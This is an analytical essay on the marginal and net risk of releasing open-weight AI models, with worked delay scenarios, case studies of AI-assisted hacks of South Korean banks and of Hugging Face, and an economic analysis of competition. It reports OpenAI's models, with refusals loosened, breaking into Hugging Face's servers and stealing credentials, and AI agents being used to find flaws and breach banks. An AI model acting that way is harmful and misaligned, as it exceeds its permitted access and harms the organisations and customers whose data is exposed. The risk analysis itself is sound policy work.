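Releasing a capable open model may not make the world more dangerous, because criminals may already have tools that are just as good and defenders can use the model too. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives six steps for doing this, adapted from threat modelling in computer security.

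### The six steps

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone scammer and a government's hackers need separate analyses.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Scammers were sending phishing emails long before anyone could download a language model.
3. List the existing defences. Some are technical, such as spam filters, and others are legal, such as laws against distributing child abuse material.
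4. Look for evidence of added risk. An open model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little. An analyst can also compare an open release with a closed release of the same model, but then has to check how well the closed model's safeguards work.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with defences they would build in response, perhaps using the same model.
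6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve and how much they will cost to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software many unusual inputs, and defenders could run the same tools first. In February 2024, they knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for such an attack.

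They found a considerable added risk from fake intimate images. People had long made these with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned open image model lets someone with no skill produce sexual images of a particular person, and many such models run on a phone. Social media companies can remove the images from their platforms, but not from encrypted chats. Having a copy of the model doesn't help the victim defend against this.

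### What the early studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different common worry about open models, from voice-cloning scams to bioweapons. Six of the seven were incomplete, and four had no evidence of marginal risk. The bioweapons study showed that a model could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. Two experiments that did compare language models with web search found that the models gave people no significant advantage. An incomplete study can't show that open models increase the danger, though Kapoor and colleagues point out that it isn't necessarily wrong.

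Later work has filled some of these gaps. Government testers now measure what open models can do and compare them with named closed models, which gives much better evidence about the threat. Developers sometimes make such comparisons too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biology before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as the leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. By that comparison, the release added little to what open models could already do. But the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score, so the 2024 finding about web searches is probably out of date.

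There has been less progress on defences. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and ExploitBench measures whether a model can write an exploit, not how many computers it would work on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers use marginal risk widely but inconsistently, and that many safety thresholds are set by a model's capabilities without any estimate of how likely or severe the harm would be. In November 2026, Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which considers who might attack, what the model enables, where people will run it and how resilient society is. The framework covers much of what the six steps cover, but it's a guide to making an estimate and doesn't include one.

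### A formula for net harm

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks. It is easy to add the defensive benefit, at least on paper:

net harm = H₁ − H₀ − D

H₁ is the harm that would follow the release if defenders never used the model. H₀ is the harm that would occur over the same period without the release, including harm from models that other developers would publish anyway. D is the harm that defenders prevent by using the model, beyond what they could have prevented with other tools. The marginal risk is H₁ − H₀, and the net harm is H₁ − H₀ − D. If the net harm is negative, the release makes people safer.

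The formula covers only security. A government would have to weigh other benefits separately, such as cheaper software and scientific research.

Suppose a government is thinking of delaying an open model by six months. All the numbers here are illustrative. Attackers using existing tools do $100 million of damage a month. The release would raise this to $130 million, but defenders using the model would prevent $10 million of it. The net harm of the release is 130 − 100 − 10, or $20 million a month, so a six-month delay would avoid $120 million of net harm.

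Now suppose that a foreign developer publishes an equally good open model after two months. Attackers switch to it, so the government's delay no longer hinders them. If defenders switch too, the delay has no effect in the last four months, and its total benefit falls to $40 million. But defenders may be unable to switch, because their employers forbid foreign models or the government has banned them. Then attackers do $130 million of damage a month whether or not the delay continues, while defenders lose the $10 million a month of protection that the delayed model would have given them. Over four months they lose $40 million, which cancels out the gain from the first two.

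| Illustrative case | Damage in months 1–2 | Damage in months 3–6 | Total | Avoided by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $240m | $480m | $720m | |
| Delay, no substitute | $200m | $400m | $600m | $120m |
| Delay, substitute that defenders use | $200m | $480m | $680m | $40m |
| Delay, substitute that defenders don't use | $200m | $520m | $720m | $0 |

More generally, if the substitute arrives after *t* months, with *t* no greater than six, the delay avoids 20*t* million dollars of net harm when defenders use the substitute and (30*t* − 60) million when they don't. If defenders don't use a substitute that arrives after one month, the delay adds 30 million dollars of net harm.

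Restrictions also cost money to enforce. If this one had a fixed cost of $60 million, it would be worth having only if no substitute appeared, or if one took more than three months to arrive (four if defenders didn't use it). The government has to decide before it knows whether a substitute will appear, when, and whether defenders will use it. If it thought there was a 50% chance that no substitute would appear and a 50% chance that one would arrive after two months and defenders would use it, it should expect the delay to avoid $80 million, so the restriction would be worth its $60 million cost.

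The example assumes that a release causes the same damage every month. A release might instead set off a burst of attacks that dies down as defenders adapt. In that case, a delay mostly postpones the burst, unless defenders use the time to prepare.

### The South Korean bank breaches

Nobody has real values for H₁, H₀ and D, but two incidents in 2026 give some idea of what goes into them.

On 30 September, news emerged that someone had been breaking into South Korean banks. The intruder exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Most of the known victims were customers of Yegaram Savings Bank, which reported 40,000, or Shinhan Bank, which reported about 25,000. Some Shinhan customers' incomes and loan limits also leaked. KB Kookmin reported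 119 victims and Hana 89, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

The evidence about AI comes mainly from the security company CrowdStrike, which traced the attacks to one internet address and found that the attacker had left folders open to the public. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) summarises its findings. The attacker found flaws and broke into services mainly with ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses AI agents to test a network's security by attacking it. ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a closed American model, in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and asked Claude to help find Telegram groups where the stolen data might sell.

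CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It found a request to draft a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, but the same person had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. The police have not ruled out an organised group.

The attacker may not have run downloaded weights. CrowdStrike thinks they probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which quotes CrowdStrike via BleepingComputer. In principle, a reseller can see its customers' traffic and cut them off. The attacker also used Grok, so it is hard to say that only an open model would have worked. Although the breaches are good evidence that AI agents help criminals, they are weaker evidence that publishing weights does.

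It's also unclear how much the AI added. South Korean financial companies have reported 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, and investigators have identified the attackers in only two of them, according to *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (The Korea Times, 2026). Breaching seven institutions within days is a much faster rate, although the 18 may include some of the same attacks. The banks' defences were also poor, and the head of the country's Financial Services Commission told parliament that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". A competent human hacker might have broken into the same banks, but more slowly.

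The damage may go well beyond the leaked records. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion in 11 days. Some of that money would have moved anyway, and customers who moved it haven't lost it. But an estimate of H₁ that counts only stolen records leaves out the harm from lost trust.

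ARTEX's developer responded to the attacks by making the program closed-source and promising to release no more public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This made little difference to people who already had the program. About a week later, from 17 October, CrowdStrike observed a group it calls Vapor Panda, which it links to China, using ARTEX and DeepSeek against targets in at least 14 countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists foreign ministries and American defence organisations among the targets, and notes that no government or victim has confirmed the findings. Professional spies could presumably have attacked some of these organisations without ARTEX, so it may mainly help them attack more places at once.

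In a joint report on Chinese open models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee call the South Korean breaches "an early warning". That seems fair as a warning about cheap AI hacking, but the committees use it to argue against open-weight models in particular, and there is little evidence for that part of their argument.

### Hugging Face's investigation

The best-documented defensive use of an open model is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run code on one of the company's servers, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted AI agents to determine from it which credentials the intruder had touched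 and which actions were decoys.

This meant giving a model large quantities of real attack commands, so the closed models refused. Kapoor and colleagues had warned in 2024 that companies running closed models would struggle to separate legitimate security work from misuse. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. The company says the work took hours rather than the usual days.

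Unlike the South Korean case, this one depended on downloadable weights, since Hugging Face ran the model itself. But the benefit was small compared with what people sometimes claim. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, with help from other AI tools, before it used GLM-5.2 to understand the attack and respond faster. Nobody has estimated how much damage this prevented, and it is the company's own guess that the work would otherwise have taken "days". A slightly older open model might also have been good enough, in which case GLM-5.2 itself added less.

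Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2 if it had joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme before the attack. The programme gives legitimate security teams closed models with weaker filters, and Vectra AI, a security company, notes that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to it. However, Hugging Face would have had to send the credentials to OpenAI. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

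The incident also should not count as harm from open models, because the models that broke in were closed. OpenAI had reduced their refusals to test their hacking skills.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported David Sacks's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. But Sacks wrote this on 19 July, about a week before Moonshot published K3's weights. If the claim is right, the defenders benefited because K3 didn't refuse the work, and a closed model with the same policy on refusals would have helped them as much.

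### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders have advantages in software. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a company can search its full source code for flaws before release, and each fix protects every updated copy. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders can watch for attacks on their own systems at a scale attackers can't match.

This works only where people install the fix. Microsoft published a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, because their owners hadn't installed the patch. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014, so its users had no public patch until the attack had begun. Old routers, factory controllers and medical scanners have the same problem today, so nobody will fix the flaws that a better model finds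 in them.

Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. ExploitBench measures roughly this skill, and GLM-5.3 did far better on it than its predecessor. As models improve at this, defenders have less time between the release of a fix and the first attacks. They gain from AI only if they can install patches faster as well as find flaws faster.

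Defenders also have to be able to use a released model. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the risk from automated flaw-finding assumed that defenders would invest in AI tools and keep better access to them than attackers had. South Korea's banks didn't fit this assumption, because rules that keep their internal systems separate from outside networks limited their use of external AI services. An open model could in principle run inside a bank's own network, so these banks are a good example of who might benefit from open weights. But they had to wait for compliance approval, which the attacker didn't need.

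Openness therefore probably helps the makers of software that updates itself, such as web browsers, and hurts people who rely on neglected systems. The gains to the first group may not help the people who are harmed. Defenders would be better off if only they had the strongest models, as with trusted access to a closed model. But somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and small hospitals or foreign companies may be left out. Open weights are available to all of them, but also to attackers.

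Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but no Western regulator authorised any Covid vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of that time. A model that designs vaccines faster would therefore save only days from a process that takes most of a year, and people would remain unvaccinated in the meantime.

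Defenders can do more before an outbreak. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus, and governments can stockpile masks and monitor sewage for new pathogens. These measures are important, but defenders rarely need an openly released model to carry them out. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that intervening at these later stages may work better than limiting information, because a lack of information might not be the main thing stopping an attacker. Their argument is weaker now because models, which used to mostly repeat facts, also help with troubleshooting.

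Biological risk is also hard to put into the formula because the worst outcome is rare and enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by one in 100,000. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, but most likely no attack happens and the release looks harmless. Years without an attack would be weak evidence about whether the estimate was right. Waiting for demonstrated harm, as requested in the July letter, is reasonable for bank hacking, where the first incident is unlikely to be the worst, but it's a bad rule for pandemics.

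### When each release is judged against the last

Judging each release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds, can let small increases accumulate. Suppose a regulator allows any release that increases harm by less than 10%, and ten developers in turn each publish a model that increases it by 5%. Every release passes, but harm ends up 63% higher. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". It adds that developers of open models shouldn't rely on comparisons with closed models either, because if a company withdraws the closed model, the open one no longer just duplicates what is already available.

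Medical regulators face a similar problem when manufacturers keep updating diagnostic software. In 2019, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* simulated one case in which each new version got slightly worse on one measure of accuracy and improved by half as much on another. Quality steadily declined when the simulated regulator compared each version only with the last one it had approved. Requiring each version to be acceptable compared with every earlier version kept the decline under control.

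Evaluators can also judge a release against a fixed limit on total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* says that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they can tolerate, then use marginal risk to judge whether a particular measure is proportionate. Nobody has agreed on that limit, and Tse and colleagues write that thresholds specific to open-weight models don't exist yet. They recommend setting the warning levels lower than for closed models because the developer can't add protections after release.

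Defenders of the marginal risk approach argue, correctly, that if an equivalent model is already available, a developer who holds back gives up the benefits of release and prevents almost no harm. This is why gpt-oss looked fairly safe to release. But every developer can point to the others' models and make the same argument, including a developer about to release a model slightly riskier than any of them.

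The two sides are answering different questions. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single developer that can't affect what others do. A government writing a rule for all developers should compare a world with the rule to a world without it, over several years, and count every release the rule would stop. It can't count releases that it has no power to stop, such as a foreign substitute. The medical comparison also fails here, because a regulator controls every approved version of a device, but no government controls every AI developer.

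### Using the lag to prepare

Total risk need not keep rising as models improve, because defences can improve too. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even with more capable models. Improving defences takes time, which is the best argument for valuing a lag between closed and open models. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can give vetted defenders a head start. For example, the organisations that Anthropic let use Mythos Preview had about four months to look for flaws in their systems before criminals had a comparable open model.

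In the worked example, the head start that a delay gives defenders can prevent more damage than the delay itself. Suppose defenders use the two months before the foreign model appears to fix their worst flaws. Because those flaws stay fixed, this prevents a further $15 million of damage in each of the next four months. The delay then avoids $100 million of damage instead of $40 million.

But the time is worth this much only if defenders use it. South Korean regulators had been discussing looser network-separation rules since June 2026, so that banks could use AI to find their weaknesses faster, and were still discussing them when the attacks came in late September. Afterwards, as Park reports, the banks began hiring specialists and using AI to test their own defences, though they could have done much of this earlier.

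How long a lag must be to be useful also depends on the threat. Four months is enough time to patch a web browser many times, and it might be enough for a bank to find an exposed loan-inquiry page. It is far too short to replace every obsolete medical scanner or build vaccine factories, so a lag of a few months would do little to protect people from a biological attack unless governments had already started preparing.

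## What open weights do to competition and the concentration of AI

The economic case for open weights, which an estimate of net harm leaves out, is that they make AI cheaper and give customers more suppliers to choose from. Supporters also argue that open weights keep a few companies from controlling a technology everyone will depend on. There is good evidence that open weights lower prices, but the argument about control is only partly right, because publishing a model spreads the ability to use it much more widely than the ability to make the next one.

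### Why published weights lower prices

A developer spends heavily on training a model before it can sell it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates of $79 million for the computing that trained GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each additional answer costs very little by comparison. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, so it can charge well above the running cost and recover what it spent on training. Once a developer publishes the weights, any company with enough chips can host the same model and sell access to it without having paid for the training. If one host charges much more than the cost of renting chips, another can undercut it, and customers with their own chips can run the model themselves.

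Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied the market for AI models in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models and choose among hosts. The number of hosting companies rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because new companies began hosting open models. Some open models had more than 20 hosts, while most closed models had one. Weighted by usage, 10.5% of open-model prices changed in a given week, compared with 0.9% of closed-model prices. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score on a combined benchmark index.

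Open weights don't always lead to this competition. In the same data, 137 open models had only one host. Licences can also limit it, as Kimi K3's does for large hosts. That may be why most of the model's first hosts charged the same price as Moonshot.

K3 was also expensive for an open model. The table gives prices per million tokens around K3's launch in July 2026, from figures that Taboga collected. The last column shows what it cost to run every test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark. That total is a better guide to a customer's bill than the price per token, because some models use many more tokens than others to reach an answer.

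| Model | Weights | Input price | Output price | Cost of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its bill for these tests was only 29% lower because it used about 130 million output tokens, twice the median. DeepSeek R1 had a much larger price advantage in January 2025, when it cost about one twenty-seventh as much as OpenAI's o1-preview. The cheapest model in the table, Grok 4.5, is closed. Closed developers evidently also cut prices to win customers, so restricting open models would not end price competition.

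### Who has switched

Customers were slow to take up the cheaper open models. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue on OpenRouter, though they were six times as expensive on average. Nagle describes the findings in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. He and Yue estimate that moving work to open models wherever that made sense would save about $25 billion a year, MIT Sloan reports. The estimate uses benchmark scores to measure what customers get. Demirer and colleagues also found customers reluctant to switch, and took this as a sign that closed models have advantages that benchmarks miss.

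Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Their traffic grew from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but total traffic grew from 7.5 trillion to 58 trillion. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, gives open-weight models 69.1% of the traffic he could classify as open or closed.

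Closed models' share of the money is probably much larger. If their tokens still cost six times as much as open ones, which is an assumption, their share of revenue would be

(0.309 × 6) / (0.309 × 6 + 0.691) ≈ 73%

This fits the OpenRouter data in *State of AI* (2026), where closed models handled the high-value tasks and open models handled the low-cost, high-volume ones.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly start-ups and app developers who can change models easily, so its figures probably exaggerate how far the wider economy has moved to open models. Some larger companies are moving too. According to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, AT&T runs about 25% of its AI work on open models and expects to reach 80%, citing lower costs and more control over its data. Lindy, a start-up mentioned by Taboga, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to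 save several million dollars.

### What closed developers can still charge for

Taboga argues that customers buy a service, of which the weights are only one part. They also want software that connects the model to their files and tools, enough chips to answer quickly, and a company they can hold liable if something goes wrong. A hospital that downloads a model from Hugging Face doesn't get a company it can hold liable. Firms that have built their work around Claude Code would have to set up permissions and integrations again if they switched to another product.

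Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights allowed companies with spare chips to serve the customers Moonshot couldn't, and gave those companies a share of the income.

Share prices offer some evidence about who loses when a strong open model appears. Nvidia fell 17% after R1, as investors worried that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. In the days around K3's announcement, Nvidia fell 4.6%, while Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open models, fell 35% and 17%. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet listed, fell 5.0% and 1.8%. Taboga doesn't claim that K3 caused these falls, since chip stocks were already dropping and the war between the United States and Iran had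 flared up again. But the pattern suggests investors saw K3 as a greater threat to other sellers of near-frontier models than to the companies at the frontier.

### Whether free models discourage investment

Low prices could slow AI development if they leave nobody able to afford to build the next model. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* goes further, arguing that China gives away comparable models to remove the profit that motivates American research.

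Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that if customers keep paying for the frontier, free substitutes pose little threat to it, and if they stop paying, they have decided that it wasn't worth the price. Stout leaves out the possibility that customers value a new ability highly but wait four months for a free model that has it, so the company that developed the ability never recovers its costs. Governments grant patents to deal with this problem in other industries. People who think frontier AI is moving too fast might welcome any resulting slowdown.

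There is little sign of one so far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so R1 clearly didn't stop companies from buying chips. Copying is also harder than it sounds. Suppose a model distilled from a stronger one has a small probability ε of departing from what its teacher would have done at each step of a task, independently of the other steps. Over *T* steps, the probability of at least one departure is

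1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it will go off course in 63% of 100-step tasks. Taboga points out that a model trained by trial and error has practised recovering from its own mistakes, unlike one that only imitates a teacher. Open developers can do their own trial-and-error training, but it costs more than copying a teacher's answers.

Open-weight developers may have more trouble paying for research than closed developers do. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, expects open models to create more value overall than closed ones, but with that value spread across many companies. It suggests that open developers may eventually lack the revenue to cover rising research costs. A company that earns money from hosting a model under a permissive licence would have no obligation to help pay for its successor.

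### How rules can favour large developers

A rule that treats every developer alike can be much harder on small ones. If a government required safety tests that cost $2 million per model, they would add 1.2% to the costs of a developer that spends $170 million on training, and 36% to the costs of one that spends $5.6 million, roughly what DeepSeek reported for the base model behind R1. These percentages are somewhat too high, because neither training figure includes salaries or earlier experiments, but the difference between them would remain.

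The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. If the tests cost *F* and apply only to models with training budgets above a threshold *T*, they cost less than *F*/*T* of the training budget for any model they cover. For tests that cost $2 million and a threshold of $100 million, that limit is 2%. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its main cost threshold at $100 million.

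| Illustrative training budget | Tests for everyone | Tests above $100m only |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6m | 36% | 0% |
| $100m | 2% | 2% |
| $170m | 1.2% | 1.2% |

So testing does not have to ruin small companies. But models that are cheap to train can be powerful. If DeepSeek's figures are right, which analysts have questioned, a $100 million threshold would have exempted R1, which performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model. A regulator could give every model a short screening test and require the full set only for those that score highly. If screening cost $50,000, it would add 0.9% to the $5.6 million budget. A small developer whose model turned out to be dangerous would still have to pay for the full set, unless the government paid for it.

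Exemptions for small companies do not help larger open-weight developers meet duties that require control over users. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that even a large developer of a frontier open-weight model could not have met SB 1047's monitoring and other post-release obligations, because it has no control over downloaded copies. A closed developer could meet the same obligations with systems it already runs, so the rule would favour closed models even though it does not mention openness.

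Unclear liability also favours large companies, which have lawyers and can survive a lawsuit. The White House's draft order on Chinese models, for example, would have made American hosts liable for breaches. Microsoft could probably have taken that risk, but many of the 90 hosts that Demirer and colleagues counted could not. If they had dropped out, the remaining hosts would have had less reason to keep prices low.

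Rules can also favour open models. An American export rule of January 2025, which the government later abandoned, required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not cover open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

### Who would gain

Opponents of restrictions suspect that closed developers want such rules because their rivals can't meet them. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulated companies get the government to write rules that serve them. David Sacks had made this accusation before the July letter. Masnick (2026) makes it against Anthropic in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and Masnick thinks it wants to ban everything that makes such models good. Stout thinks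 a ban would give a few American firms a legally protected position and encourage them to lobby to keep it.

The accusation fits some of Anthropic's proposals better than others. Mandatory testing would apply to its own models too, and a threshold could spare small competitors. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would remove many of Anthropic's cheapest rivals, but Dario Amodei opposes such a ban. Chip controls and action against distillation would help Anthropic most directly, since they would slow the developers of the best open models. Amodei's security reasons for them could still be correct.

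The signatories of the July letter have just as much at stake. Masnick says that Nvidia put the letter together. Taboga describes a general principle from the history of software: a company that controls something scarce benefits when everything people use alongside it becomes cheap. Nvidia, which sells chips, is the obvious example. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, so they can earn money from a model that someone else paid to train. They also have a stake in the other side, because they have invested in closed developers (Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon in both OpenAI and Anthropic). Palantir sells software to governments and has urged customers abroad to use open-weight models to "control their fate", Lawfare reports.

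### What remains concentrated

In *Why "Open" AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue that openness alone does not change who holds power in AI. They grant that openness lets people examine, reuse and build on a model. But training a competitive model takes computing power, data and paid labour, which large companies control, and people often build with programming frameworks that started at Meta and Google. Big companies can release a model, benefit from outsiders' improvements and cite its openness when they argue against regulation.

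Nobel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating an AI system into components, including chips, data, code, weights and the people who build it, each of which can be more or less open. A company that publishes its weights but keeps its data and chips to itself has opened one component, and may strengthen its control over the others.

Many organisations make open models, but many of the strongest come from giants such as Alibaba or from well-funded start-ups. Of the 85 organisations whose models Demirer and colleagues found on OpenRouter, 75 made open ones. Chinese developers also get public help. Lawfare describes Chinese cities competing to hand out rewards, such as Beijing's vouchers for computing power. Open releases also don't give other developers access to the web index and YouTube data that Google can train on.

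The developer also keeps control over future releases. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. A year later, Nobel and colleagues note, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Volunteers can keep improving an open-source program after its developer abandons it. They can also fine-tune an abandoned model, but they can't afford to spend $170 million on a successor.

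Still, Widder and colleagues' conclusion is a little too bleak. A customer who can take the same model to 20 hosts is in a much stronger position than one with a single supplier. It can keep its data in-house, refuse a price rise and keep using a version it likes. But running a large model takes skill. theCUBE Research, a firm of technology analysts, rates open weights highly for control over data and operations, but warns that an organisation without the staff to run them will have to hire an outside service and give up some of that control.

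### Depending on Chinese developers

For many users, avoiding dependence on American companies has meant relying on Chinese ones. The American Action Forum reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, more than Meta's and Google's combined. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US congressional commission USCC, describes a feedback loop in which low prices attract users, their modifications improve the models, and better models attract more users.

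American dependence on Chinese models is easy to exaggerate. Senator Cotton cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on them. The American Action Forum gives what may be the same figure, but as a share of developers who build with open-source tools, a much smaller group because many start-ups use only closed models.

China could also stop supplying new models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that by July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. Beijing announced draft export controls in October, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* treats them as a possible turn away from open weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects the most powerful Chinese models to stop being free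 to download. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues instead that Beijing isn't cutting anyone off now but wants others to know it could.

Such a cut-off would take effect slowly. A company that has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it indefinitely, though the model would fall further behind each month. By contrast, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in June, customers lost access at once. Washington reversed the decision, but Lawfare reports lasting damage to foreign trust, and says that Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, now advertises a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The supply of an open model from an unfriendly country can therefore be more secure than that of a closed model from a friendly one, though the open model could contain hidden backdoors.

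Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty are building language models, and 40 of those have disclosed their method. Nineteen start from existing open weights, 17 train from scratch and four do both, so over half of the 40 rely on another developer's release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopted Chinese models uncritically, it would only replace one dependency with another.

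Lawfare compares open weights with the cheap telecom equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia took years to regain bargaining power over its network, and did so by bringing in a second Chinese supplier. The comparison is imperfect, because replacing a model is much easier than replacing thousands of phone masts, but it is stronger if the model works best with other Chinese products. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that open releases give China's chipmakers a model to optimise their hardware for. A country that bought those chips to run a free model would find it much harder to switch suppliers.

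American companies offer alternatives, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. Nvidia has published training data and recipes, as well as weights, for some Nemotron models. Brookings names Reflection and Poolside among the American start-ups working on open models, but says investors have put far less money into such companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, CNAS (2026) argued that American firms' use of free Chinese models was displacing American open-source developers.

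Banning Chinese models would give these start-ups a protected home market. Brookings compares this with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which left Americans with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers came to dominate elsewhere. Similarly, a ban wouldn't protect American start-ups from competition with free Chinese models in Brazil or Indonesia. Public funding for open models would help them in those markets too.

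### A few powerful firms or many dangerous users

If a handful of companies control the best AI, they can raise prices, turn customers away and influence the rules that govern them. Brookings calls this an "overconcentration of power". Governments can respond with competition law, price rules or public alternatives, though all of these take years. If everyone has the best AI, a small number of people will use it to hurt others, and governments can't recall the weights. This difference is a reason to be more careful about release, but a weaker one if a company could use a large enough lead in AI to escape government control.

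Releasing a dangerous model would do little to prevent that outcome. The leading companies would still have better models, more chips and the staff to use them. The public would get a model some months old, which would help with prices but give people no control over what those companies build next. The case for accepting serious risk to spread power is therefore weaker than the case for openness in general. A restriction also has to work to justify the harm it does to competition. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. If criminals can get an equivalent model elsewhere, the restriction mainly protects incumbents.

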